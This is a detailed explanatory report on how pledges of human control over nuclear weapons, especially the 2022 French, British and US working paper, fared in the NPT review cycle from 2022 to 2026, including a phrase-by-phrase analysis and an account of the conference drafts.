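# Pledges of Human Control over Nuclear Weapons in the NPT Review Cycle, 2022 to 2026

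## The NPT review cycle and the weight of a working paper

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 1970, and the United Nations counts 191 parties in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The parties meet regularly to review how the treaty is working. Since 2022 they have also argued at these meetings about whether people, rather than machines, will continue to control the use of nuclear weapons, which the treaty's text does not address. France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in a July 2022 working paper that people would, but a working paper commits only its sponsors. The effort to get similar language into a text that every party accepts failed in May 2026.

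### The treaty's bargain and Article VI

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon States, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the legal effect is still disputed, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work for delegates, still includes it among the treaty's 191 parties. A sentence addressed to "the nuclear-weapon States" therefore covers five of the nine states that have nuclear weapons.

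The states without nuclear weapons wanted something in return. In 1965 the UN General Assembly set guidelines for the negotiators, including an acceptable balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons. The resulting treaty had three "pillars": non-proliferation, disarmament, and cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Diplomats often call this a bargain, but a contributor to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, points out that not all of them accept that the pillars are equally important.

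Under Article VI of the NPT, each party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. How much this requires has long been disputed. On the narrow reading, states must make an honest attempt to negotiate but need not reach any particular result. On the broad reading, which draws on a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, the negotiations must lead to disarmament, as a commentary in InDepthNews (2026) states.

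Neither reading covers how a state should run the weapons it still has. Language on human control comes into the NPT under the heading of "risk reduction", meaning measures that make nuclear use less likely without cutting the number of weapons. Some parties are wary of that heading. In 2024 the New Agenda Coalition, a group of states that presses for disarmament, argued in a working paper that the risk lies in the existence of the weapons themselves.

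### How a review cycle runs

Article VIII, paragraph 3, provides for a conference every five years to review the treaty's operation. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), of the British think tank BASIC, stress in *The False Binary* that the article does not require the conference to produce any document. The expectation that everyone will adopt a single final document developed through practice. In 1995 the parties agreed that Review Conferences would look forward as well as back, and that the preparatory meetings would address substance as well as procedure.

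A cycle now has three Preparatory Committee sessions, each about two weeks long and a year apart, followed by a Review Conference of about four weeks. The conference opens with a general debate, then divides its work among three Main Committees. Main Committee I covers Article VI and disarmament, so most text on the control of nuclear weapons starts there. Main Committee II covers safeguards (the inspections that check that nuclear material stays in civilian use), and Main Committee III covers peaceful uses.

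In practice, decisions of substance require consensus, meaning that no party objects, so each state in effect has a veto. The written rules, however, allow a vote. Under the draft rules of procedure for 2026, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), delegates should first exhaust every effort at consensus. If they fail, the president must defer the vote for 48 hours and keep trying. After that, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided it includes a majority of the states taking part.

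Every Review Conference so far has sought consensus on its final document, even though 190 states could formally outvote one. This is because a decision on how nuclear-armed states should behave would be worth little if those states had opposed it.

### The path of one sentence

Suppose a delegation wants all parties to agree that humans will remain in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The proposed wording goes through four stages, and its status changes at each.

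A proposal usually starts in a working paper, which any party or group of parties can submit without anyone else's consent. A typical example is the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), which lists its sponsors (eleven, despite the group's name) and carries the symbol NPT/CONF.2026/PC.II/WP.11. The symbol identifies the 2026 Review Conference, the second preparatory session, and the paper's number. States that disagree with a working paper can respond with one of their own. In 2019, the United States submitted working paper 50 to object to a chair's recommendations, which had been issued as working paper 49.

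A promise in a working paper has the same weight as any other public declaration by the governments that sponsored the paper. A later government can drop the promise without asking the other parties, and a state that did not sponsor the paper has no obligations under it.

The sentence may next appear in a text by the chair of a preparatory session, who writes a summary of the discussion, and sometimes recommendations, and seeks agreement on them. When that fails, as it did at all three sessions of the latest cycle, the chair can still issue the text under his or her own authority. An objector cannot rewrite such a text but can lower its status. In 2023 Iran, with support from Russia and Syria, kept the chair's summary out of the list of working papers in the official report, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The 2024 summary was listed, but Russia insisted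 on a footnote saying it was not a consensus document, according to Ray Acheson in *NPT News in Review* (2026), a newsletter of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for disarmament. A sentence in a chair's summary is therefore evidence that somebody raised a point and that the chair thought it worth recording, but not that the parties agreed.

In a brief for an Indian defence institute, Verma (2026) explains that the chairs of the Main Committees draft reports at the Review Conference, and the president puts the final document together from them. If a delegation objects in committee, the chair can put the disputed words in square brackets, which usually mark text that is not agreed, or the committee can finish without an agreed report. In 2015 none of the three committees agreed on a report, so the whole task of drafting a final document that states could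 agree on fell to the president.

A sentence is easiest to lose at the president's draft stage. The president consults delegations and circulates revised versions, and nobody votes on single sentences. A firm objection from one government may be enough for the president to remove a sentence, since that government could otherwise block the whole document. Much of this happens in private, because under the 2026 rules the secretariat keeps summary records of the plenary and the Main Committees, while other bodies of the conference meet behind closed doors. Comparing two drafts shows which sentences were removed, but finding out who wanted them removed takes other evidence, such as a delegation's own statement or an account from someone in the room.

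On the last day, the president has one more choice, which Elbahtimy (2026) describes at the 2026 conference in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. He can put the draft forward for adoption, which forces any objector to block it publicly, or he can spare them by announcing that there is no agreement. Russia objected openly in 2022 over wording on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The president of the 2026 conference never put his draft forward. Because consensus covers the whole document, a sentence that nobody opposes can still go unadopted because of a dispute about something else.

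The sentence becomes a commitment by all the parties only if it is adopted in a final document, and only four of the eleven Review Conferences have agreed one (1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010). Its weight also depends on which part of the document it is in. The 2010 document had a 122-paragraph review of the treaty, which recorded disagreements and was not strictly a consensus text, and a separate plan of 64 actions, which the parties agreed by consensus. Most states, and the nuclear-weapon States in particular, do not regard final documents as legally binding, according to Hartwell and Spilman, and a government may join a consensus while meaning to ignore parts of it.

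Adopted text is still useful because states can hold one another to it for decades. In 2023 the chair of a working group on the review process proposed that nuclear-weapon States report on what they do to prevent unintended, unauthorised or accidental use of their weapons. The chair could present this as a way of carrying out two actions agreed in 2010. States cannot invoke an unadopted draft in this way, but they can reuse its language, as WILPF urged delegations to do with the 2022 draft before the 2026 conference.

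### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of its nuclear weapons. The details differ between states and are mostly secret, but the process has five steps, and AI could be used in any of them.

1. Warning. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine, and radars track the missile later in its flight. Computers have long sorted these signals. Machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand) could classify the faint or unfamiliar ones.
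2. Assessment. Officers judge whether the signal is a real attack, how big it is and where it is heading. An AI system could combine the sensor data with intelligence reports and attach a probability to each explanation.
3. Advice. Commanders and officials put options to the leader. Software could draft those options, rank them, or predict how the adversary would respond to each. It would then shape the menu without choosing from it.
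4. Decision. The person or persons with the authority order the use of nuclear weapons, or decline to. A machine would take this step only if a state had handed it the authority, perhaps just for the case in which an attack has killed the leadership.
5. Transmission. A coded order goes out to submarines, missile silos or air bases, where crews check that it is genuine and carry it out. AI could find a working route through damaged communications or watch for intruders in the network. It could also replace some of the crews.

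A missile fired from one continent at another arrives in about half an hour, and one fired from a nearby submarine arrives sooner, so the leader may have only minutes for the fourth step. This time pressure is a large part of both the case for automating the earlier steps and the worry about doing so.

### Human in the loop and human control

A human is in the loop when a system cannot complete an action unless a person acts. This depends on how the system is built, and one can test it by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The definition applies to a particular action, so a submarine officer who must turn a key is in the loop for the launch, even though that officer did not decide to use nuclear weapons.

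Human control is a broader idea with no settled definition. In its ordinary sense, it means that people determine what happens: they understand the situation well enough to judge it, have time to do so, and can refuse or call a halt and have that decision take effect. The treaty does not define the term. Articles I and II mention "control" over nuclear weapons, but they concern its transfer from one party to another.

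Having a human in the loop is different from having a human in control. Suppose a leader must personally authorise any launch. An AI system reports an attack with 98 per cent confidence and recommends one response. The leader has four minutes, cannot see the basis for that figure, and has advisers who are reading the same screen. If the leader approves, a human was in the loop, since there would have been no launch without that approval, but it is much less clear that a human was in control. People can also have control without being in the loop. Software may reroute messages around a broken link without anyone approving each change, yet the officers who set its limits and can switch it off may fairly claim to control it.

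Neither term means keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. WILPF separately asks nuclear-armed states not to build AI into those systems at all and to keep "meaningful human control" over the weapons. A state could meet a requirement of human control at the fourth step while using AI at the other four, but a ban on AI in command and control would rule that out.

### The meetings from 2022 to 2026

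The August 2022 conference was due in 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed it several times. Its documents kept the original year, so the July 2022 pledge has the symbol NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70.

| Meeting | Place | Date | Substantive text agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Review Conference | New York | 1–26 August 2022 | No |
| Preparatory Committee, first session | Vienna | 31 July–11 August 2023 | No |
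| Preparatory Committee, second session | Geneva | 22 July–2 August 2024 | No |
| Preparatory Committee, third session | New York | 28 April–9 May 2025 | No |
| Eleventh Review Conference | New York | 27 April–22 May 2026 | No |

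## The 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States

The pledge is a single sentence in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a three-page working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper is dated 29 July 2022, three days before the Tenth Review Conference opened. The sentence is item (vii) in a list of nine, and neither the layout nor the surrounding text gives it more emphasis than the other items.

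On 3 January 2022 the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon States declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. In July the three Western governments reaffirmed the leaders' statement and presented their paper as a way of carrying it out, consistent with Article VI. In the same paragraph they condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" and its "reckless nuclear actions", and called on Russia to recommit to the principles its leader had endorsed in January. Given this condemnation, Russia could hardly have supported the paper as a whole, whatever it thought of the individual items.

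In *The Nuclear Responsibilities Primer*, Spilman, Cervasio and colleagues (2024) place both texts in a wider diplomatic debate about what makes a nuclear-armed state responsible. They coded the statements that governments made at NPT meetings from 2000 to 2023, and found that governments use the language of responsibility to assign blame, name obligations, claim or deny the status of a responsible state, and describe conduct. In July 2022 the three governments described themselves as "responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons and called Russia's rhetoric irresponsible. They presented their promise of human control as one example of how a responsible nuclear power behaves.

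The list is in paragraph 5, under the heading of risk reduction, where France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote that they were ready to work with others on elements that the Review Conference "could endorse". The nine items cover the record of non-use since 1945, dialogue, openness about doctrine and budgets, not targeting other states, time for leaders to decide, safe custody of the weapons, human control, secure communication links between capitals, and research on verification. In the preceding paragraph, the three states conceded that risk reduction does not replace disarmament obligations.

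Item (vii) is one of the firmer items because it uses "will maintain", while others use "seek" or "are ready to work". But it is unclear what the conference would have endorsed, because the sponsors did not say whether they wanted it to welcome a promise by three states or to rewrite the sentence to cover all five nuclear-weapon States, which would have needed the agreement of China and Russia. The sponsors encouraged other states to follow their example on openness in item (iii), but did not do so for human control.

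### The sentence, phrase by phrase

After referring to existing policy, the three governments promise to "maintain human control and involvement". The promise applies to "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about the "employment" of nuclear weapons.

The opening phrase, "Consistent with long-standing policy", and the verb "maintain" present the pledge as a description of current practice. By the sponsors' own account, none of them had to change a procedure or retire a system to comply. But the pledge has no end date, so it also covers systems that the three had yet to build, and the United States was then replacing much of its nuclear command and control equipment. The sponsors do not cite the long-standing policy or say whether they mean one policy or three, so checking the claim requires consulting national documents.

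In the phrase "human control and involvement", "control" is the stronger term. A person can be involved in an action, by entering data or watching a screen, without controlling it, so "involvement" alone would have allowed a token role. What "involvement" adds to "control" is less clear. People can control a system in advance by setting its limits, so "involvement" may add a requirement that somebody also take part at the time.

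British usage from the same summer supports the opposite reading. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI that does not mention nuclear weapons, the UK Ministry of Defence insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision, or only control through the limits set for the system. Its example was a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person could react. The ministry would not necessarily treat a nuclear order the same way, but one of the pledge's three sponsors was already using "involvement" with no fixed minimum.

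In the next phrase, "all actions critical to", the word "all" means that a government cannot keep one checkpoint under human control, such as the leader's authorisation, and automate everything else. "Critical" narrows the commitment. The sponsors neither list the critical actions nor give a test for them, so each government decides for itself, probably in secret, which actions count. For example, software might sort radar returns in the warning step. The sorting is critical if the word covers any action in which a mistake could lead to a wrong decision. But a government could also say in good faith that the sorting is not critical because an officer reviews the result.

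The pledge covers "informing and executing" decisions, which goes well beyond promising that a human will make them. "Informing" adds the earlier steps of warning, assessment and advice, and "executing" adds the transmission of the order and the work of the launch crews. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, had recommended a narrower commitment that concerned only authorisation. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes the commission's wording, which asked key states to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons".

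"Informing" is harder to apply than "executing". Satellite sensors detect missile launches, so human control over informing cannot mean that people do all of it. It has to mean something like choosing which sources to trust and being able to question and overrule a result. The sponsors do not say how well a person must understand the software for that to count as control.

The sentence covers the actions that lead up to the decision and those that follow from it, but it does not explicitly say that a human makes the decision itself. The sponsors surely assumed that a human would.

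The phrase "sovereign decisions" allows three states with different constitutions to avoid naming an office-holder. They also use it to make the political claim that no ally or international body shares in the decision. The House of Commons Library's *Nuclear weapons profile* (2026) describes French policy in the same terms, saying that France could temporarily deploy nuclear forces in other allied countries, but that the decision to use them would remain the "sovereign right" of its president.

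However, the adjective does not specify which person decides. A leader could delegate authority to officers in case an attack kills the leadership, and a human would still be in control. A machine that launched on its own in the same circumstances would be very hard to reconcile with the pledge, because no person would be controlling the execution, even if a leader had once decided to switch the machine on.

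"Employment" is the military word for use. The pledge covers "decisions concerning" employment, which is broader than "decisions to use", so it seems to include a decision to hold fire or to stop a nuclear exchange. It probably does not cover decisions to raise the alert level or move warheads.

### A pledge about AI that does not mention AI

France, the United Kingdom and the United States do not mention artificial intelligence or automation in the working paper. This has the advantage that the pledge applies to a crude automatic trigger as well as to machine learning, and will not go out of date when the technology changes. But the three states accept no limit on where AI may be used in nuclear command and control, no standard for testing it, and no duty to disclose its use.

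Officials later described the pledge as one about AI, which the 2022 text does not mention. In May 2024 a senior US official urged China and Russia to match declarations by the three states that only humans, and never AI, would decide on using nuclear weapons, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons*, which relayed a Reuters report. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* identifies him as Paul Dean of the State Department. His version covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and omits most of the 2022 pledge's scope, which includes informing and executing that decision.

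### Time to decide, and positive control

In item (v), the sponsors say that they continue to put in place procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. Human control depends on having such time, so item (v) supports the pledge in item (vii). However, the sponsors do not specify how many minutes leaders should have, and they do not promise to change how quickly their forces can launch.

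The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the main public statement of US nuclear policy, argued that robust and redundant sensors would detect an attack in time for a "deliberative process". It also argued that US forces could survive a first strike, so the president would not have to launch before the missiles landed. According to the review, there would be time for full deliberation in "the most plausible scenarios". The department kept the ability to launch during an attack but said that it did not rely on doing so.

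*The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, a critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, gives the department some credit for that posture but objects that the president could still have only ten minutes between the first warning and the first explosion. The two accounts are compatible, because a president who is willing to absorb the attack has time to think, while one who wants to fire before it lands has about ten minutes and has to rely on whatever the warning system reports. Human control over the "informing" of a decision matters most in the second case, which is also where item (v) offers the least.

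In item (vi) the sponsors say they keep their weapons "safe, secure and under persistent positive control" to prevent accidents, incidents and unauthorised detonations. Control here means that a weapon cannot detonate without an authorised order. Locks and codes help ensure this, and a lock works without anyone present, so positive control is not a kind of human control.

A false alarm shows why the difference matters. Suppose a warning system falsely reports an attack, and the leader believes the report and orders a launch. The order is genuine and the codes are correct, so the measures in item (vi) would not stop it. Preventing the mistake would require enough time to doubt the report and people able to question it before it reaches the leader.

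### Where the wording came from

The British government had published a version of the pledge six weeks earlier, in June 2022. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) said that, whatever use the ministry made of AI in its strategic systems, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It also strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. The strategy added the word "human" to an earlier statement in the UK Government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021), which said that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons and that this ensures "political control" at all times.

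The ministry worried that AI could encourage escalation at machine speed, but it also thought that AI could make miscalculation less likely by improving modelling and helping people make better-informed decisions. The British formula follows from both views, because it allows AI in strategic systems but promises human control.

Item (ii) of the joint paper, on dialogue between states with and without nuclear weapons, repeats a sentence of Britain's June strategy almost word for word. Item (vii) does not use the strategy's wording on human control. It omits the reference to AI, the appeal to other states and the word "political", which in the strategy places control with an elected leader rather than the armed forces. It adds that human control covers both informing and executing decisions.

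The closest match to item (vii) comes from the United States. The Department of Defense published the Nuclear Posture Review on 27 October 2022, three months after the working paper, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The table compares the joint sentence with the one in the review and with a later version from the US national report to the 2026 Review Conference, as quoted by the Arms Control Association.

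| Element | Joint pledge, July 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | US national report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Not addressed | "In all cases" | "in all cases" |
| Verb | "will maintain" | "will maintain" | "retain" |
| Human role | "human control and involvement" | a human "in the loop" | a human "in the loop" |
| Actions covered | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | "informing and executing" |
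| Whose decisions | "sovereign decisions" | "decisions by the President" | "the President's decisions" |
| Subject of the decisions | "concerning nuclear weapons employment" | "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" | "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment" |

The two texts of 2022 share the whole phrase about which actions count, almost certainly not by coincidence. The page of the review with the "in the loop" sentence also has counterparts to the joint paper's items (iv), on targeting, (v), on time to decide, and (vi), on unauthorised use. Elsewhere the department refers to the same "special charge to be responsible custodians" as the joint paper. Either the Americans supplied much of paragraph 5 or the department later borrowed from it. The publication dates do not establish which, because the October document was the unclassified edition of a review that officials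 had presumably been drafting for months.

Where the sentences differ, the American one is mostly more definite. It names the president, allows no exceptions, and expressly covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. "In the loop" is also easier to test than "control", at least for weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Department of Defense defined the term in 2012 to mean that the system must require a human operator to select targets and authorise engaging them. That definition does not fully fit informing a decision, where there may be no target to authorise. A person who only approves a machine's proposals is also in the loop, but not clearly in control.

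The public record shows no comparable French text from before July 2022. France's policy on military AI goes back at least to 2019, when the defence minister gave a speech on the subject at Saclay in April and a ministry task force reported in September. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) cites both, but they dealt with AI in defence generally. The Arms Control Association's entry for France begins with the joint working paper. For France, the claim of a "long-standing policy" rests mainly on the president's personal authority over nuclear use, which does not cover how machines inform or carry out the decision.

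The July paper was probably the first joint commitment by nuclear-armed states to human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association lists commitments by country and includes no earlier joint one. It does not list the five leaders' statement of January 2022 as a commitment on human control. But neither the association nor the sponsors claim that the paper was the first, and Britain had already made its own pledge in June.

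### National policy in 2025 and 2026

All three governments still stand by some version of the pledge, but they have resisted making it a UN demand. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against it, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

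They did so even though the preamble quotes their own wording. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes the "long-standing policy" on human control and involvement, but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom. For the United States, it cites a November 2024 statement with China on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which does not mention informing or executing that decision. The resolution does not explain why it leaves the United States out when attributing the long-standing policy.

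The American omission and the American vote should not be read as a withdrawal. In its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation declared at the same session that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". A government can object to the UN setting rules on AI and still keep a policy of its own, and the national report of 2026 shows that the United States did.

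British policy has changed least. Two ministers of the government that took office in July 2024 have repeated the earlier position. The UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations* quotes Luke Pollard promising "human political control" at all times, however the ministry uses AI in its strategic systems. In a separate answer, also reported by the UK Defence Journal, Lord Coaker confirmed that research on AI was continuing and that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. He declined to say more because the government does not discuss the details of nuclear command and control. Parliament can therefore hold ministers to the principle but has no public means of checking how they apply it.

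France relies on the joint text. The Arms Control Association reports that France's national report to the 2026 Review Conference recalled the 2022 commitment under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. France, the United Kingdom and the Biden administration had also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. The blueprint repeats the operative words of paragraph 5(vii).

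The United States has changed its wording most. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which the Arms Control Association quotes, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use must take "positive human actions". A statute is harder to drop than a working paper, but the principle as worded there covers the execution of the decision and not the information that reaches the president.

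The Trump administration's national report restores "informing" and keeps "in all cases", but drops "all actions critical to". Dropping that phrase could widen the promise, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it non-critical. It could also weaken the promise, because the 2022 review required a human in the loop for every critical action, whereas the new sentence seems to allow one human somewhere in informing the president and one somewhere in carrying out the order. The wording does not show which reading the administration intended. By the United States' own account to the other delegations, the administration presented the report at a side event during the conference.

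## The 2022 Review Conference and its unadopted final document

On 26 August 2022, the last day of the Tenth Review Conference, its president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, offered the parties a final document, and Russia blocked it. Under the document, the nuclear-weapon States would have promised better crisis communication, low alert levels and more time for decisions, but not human control over their weapons. Human control would therefore have remained a pledge by three governments even if the parties had adopted the document.

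### What other states wanted on risk and technology

The five nuclear-weapon States had submitted a joint working paper, *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), almost eight months before the pledge. It is a good guide to what China and Russia would accept before the invasion of Ukraine. The five wanted to prevent nuclear use resulting from misperception, miscommunication or miscalculation. Their remedies were talks about doctrine, notice of missile launches, crisis hotlines and tools that "increase time for decision-making". They also restated that they do not target their weapons at any state's territory. They did not mention AI, automation, cyberattacks or human control.

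In July, France, the United Kingdom and the United States included items on targeting, decision time and secure communications that partly overlapped with what China and Russia had endorsed in December. They also added human control, which China and Russia had not endorsed then.

States without nuclear weapons addressed automation and cyber threats most fully. Austria was at first the only sponsor of a paper on nuclear risks, according to *Working papers submitted to the 2022 NPT Review Conference* by Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. On 10 August, Austria issued a revised version, *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022), or WP.60/Rev.1, with sixteen co-sponsors, nine of them Latin American.

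The seventeen states argued in paragraph 1 that hypersonic missiles cut reaction time, that hacking creates new vulnerabilities, and that automation "has further heightened the potential for error and fast-tracked escalation". In paragraph 15 they named two technical causes of the growing risk of a nuclear detonation: the vulnerability of nuclear command and control and early-warning networks to cyberattack, and "the growing automation of weapon systems". The second phrase covers weapons in general, and the sponsors did not say which steps of nuclear command and control a machine should not perform.

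Most of their remedies concerned the weapons' readiness for launch. In paragraphs 19(h) and (i) they asked nuclear-armed states to give up launch-on-warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. In 19(l) they asked for protection of command and control systems from cyber threats. They also wanted states to avoid platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since an adversary may mistake one for the other. They proposed that nuclear-armed states report regularly to the UN Secretary-General on alert levels and measures against accidental or unauthorised use, and that he publish the reports.

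WP.60/Rev.1 contains no request for human control, and its approach to risk is very different from that of the three nuclear-weapon States. If a false alarm gave a leader ten minutes to respond, the pledge would keep people in control of every critical action, but the leader could still order a launch in response to the false report. Under the Austrian proposal, the leader would have no option to launch on warning, so there would be time to discover the error, however much software the warning system used. However, a state could give up launch-on-warning and still automate the transmission of a launch order. The pledge would rule that out, at least if the automation left nobody in control of the launch.

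The two groups also disagreed about how well existing procedures work. The three nuclear-weapon States promised to "maintain" them. Austria and its co-sponsors wrote in paragraph 2 that luck, "rather than control procedures", seemed to have prevented disaster on several occasions, though they acknowledged that data on near misses comes mostly from the more open countries. If they are right, a promise to maintain those procedures is not very reassuring. But near misses can also support the pledge of human control. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of an American attack to be false, and an automatic system might have passed it on.

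A third paper, the Stockholm Initiative's *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022), did mention AI. The Initiative, a group of states that promotes step-by-step disarmament, revised the paper on 12 August with the support of 31 countries, including US allies such as Germany, Japan and Canada. In paragraph 8(d)(iii), the group asked the five nuclear-weapon States to work on keeping new technologies, "notably in the digital realm (cyber, artificial intelligence, machine learning)", from creating or worsening nuclear risks, and to consider how some technologies might reduce risks. In paragraph 10(b)(iii), it called for more research on the subject. The group was asking for discussion and study, whereas the three nuclear-weapon States had already offered a rule for their own forces, though without mentioning AI.

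### The dispute over "responsible" nuclear-weapon States

Many states without nuclear weapons objected to treating risk reduction as a matter of managing the weapons well. The NPT Review Conference's *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022) of Main Committee I, held on 4 August, records their objections. Egypt, speaking for the New Agenda Coalition, supported urgent proposals to reduce nuclear risk but warned that without a direct link to elimination such measures "at best sustained the illusion that humans could live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". Jordan, speaking for the Arab Group, called possession by the five nuclear-weapon states "a temporary arrangement, not an entitlement". Indonesia, speaking for the non-aligned parties, went further and called mere possession inconsistent with international humanitarian law.

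None of these speakers named the July paper, but their argument applies to its title, "Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States", and to the sponsors' description of themselves as "responsible custodians". If possessing nuclear weapons is itself wrong, no set of practices can make it responsible. A state can also follow a list of good practices indefinitely without dismantling a warhead. Human control is a clear example because it is a rule for how to use the weapons.

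France, the United Kingdom and the United States had addressed this in paragraph 4 of the paper, where they recognised that strategic risk reduction "does not replace disarmament obligations" and called it a complementary and necessary step. They also listed disarmament measures, including support for the treaty banning nuclear tests and for talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons.

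This answers the charge that the three were offering risk reduction in place of disarmament, but it does not fully answer the charge that they were making possession look acceptable. A government can admit a duty to disarm some day and still present its arsenal as legitimate in the meantime. The three promised to work towards "conditions that would allow for" the elimination of nuclear weapons, although critics had complained about conditions, with Jordan accusing certain nuclear-weapon States of attaching them to Article VI. The joint paper of December 2021 also gives the critics some support, because in it the five described the safety and security of their weapons as "essential to sustaining a credible and effective deterrent".

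A final document could have included human control despite the disagreement. Austria and its co-sponsors had addressed the same difficulty in paragraph 18 of their paper, writing that support for measures to reduce risk "does not imply support for any possession or use of nuclear weapons". A similar disclaimer would have let critics of possession accept a sentence on human control, and the committee chairs were already including such disclaimers in their drafts.

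### From the committee drafts to the president's last text

Main Committee I drafted the review of how states had carried out their disarmament duties, while a smaller group within it, Subsidiary Body 1, drafted commitments for the future. Any promise of human control belonged most naturally among those commitments.

The table compares three stages: the *Draft Report of Subsidiary Body 1* (2022), the NPT Review Conference's revised draft report of Main Committee I (2022), and the president's last text, the *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), or WP.77. The actions in the last column are the numbered commitments under paragraph 187 of WP.77.

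| Subject | Subsidiary Body 1, 12 August | Main Committee I, 16 August | WP.77, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | "minimize vulnerabilities" and "avoid any actions" that could increase nuclear risks (para. 20(g)) | Nothing | Dialogue on "the potential implications of emerging technologies" (action 37(a)) |
| Alert levels and time to decide | "reduce the operational status of nuclear weapons systems" (para. 20(e)) | "concrete and measurable steps to reduce the alert status" (para. 15) | "lowest possible alert levels" and more time for decision-making (action 37(c)) |
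| Risk reduction and disarmament | "not a substitute" but "a catalyst" (para. 18) | "does not legitimize the continued existence of nuclear weapons" (para. 18) | "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" (action 36) |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The passage on technology lost most of its force between 12 and 26 August. The 12 August text would have required the nuclear-weapon States to reduce vulnerabilities linked to "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities" and to avoid making nuclear risks worse through them. The second duty was vague, but other parties could have used it to challenge a state that automated part of its nuclear command and control in a dangerous way. Under the 26 August text, a state could have installed any system and complied by discussing the implications.

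The passages on alert levels and disarmament changed in more mixed ways. "Lowest possible" leaves each government to judge what is possible, and the last text omits Austria's demand to end launch-on-warning. The commitment to develop procedures that "increase the time available for decision-making" was somewhat stronger than the July paper's matching item, which promised only "sufficient time". Critics of possession lost the words "does not legitimize" but gained "nor a prerequisite", which meant that states could not put off disarmament until risk reduction had succeeded.

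Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* gives the dates of the successive drafts. The two committee texts were merged on 19 August. The Dutch delegate told the committee that day that the merged draft reflected the middle ground, according to the NPT Review Conference's record of the committee's eighth meeting (2022). But no Main Committee reached agreement, and the chairs passed their texts on as working papers, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022). The president issued his first draft final document, CRP.1, on 22 August. He then moved the negotiations into closed plenaries and a small group under Finland's ambassador, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. He issued two revisions on 25 August.

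The committee texts of 12 and 16 August contained no wording on human control, and neither did the disarmament commitments in the president's last text. A sentence on it could have been added after 16 August and removed before the conference ended, but there is no trace of one in WP.77.

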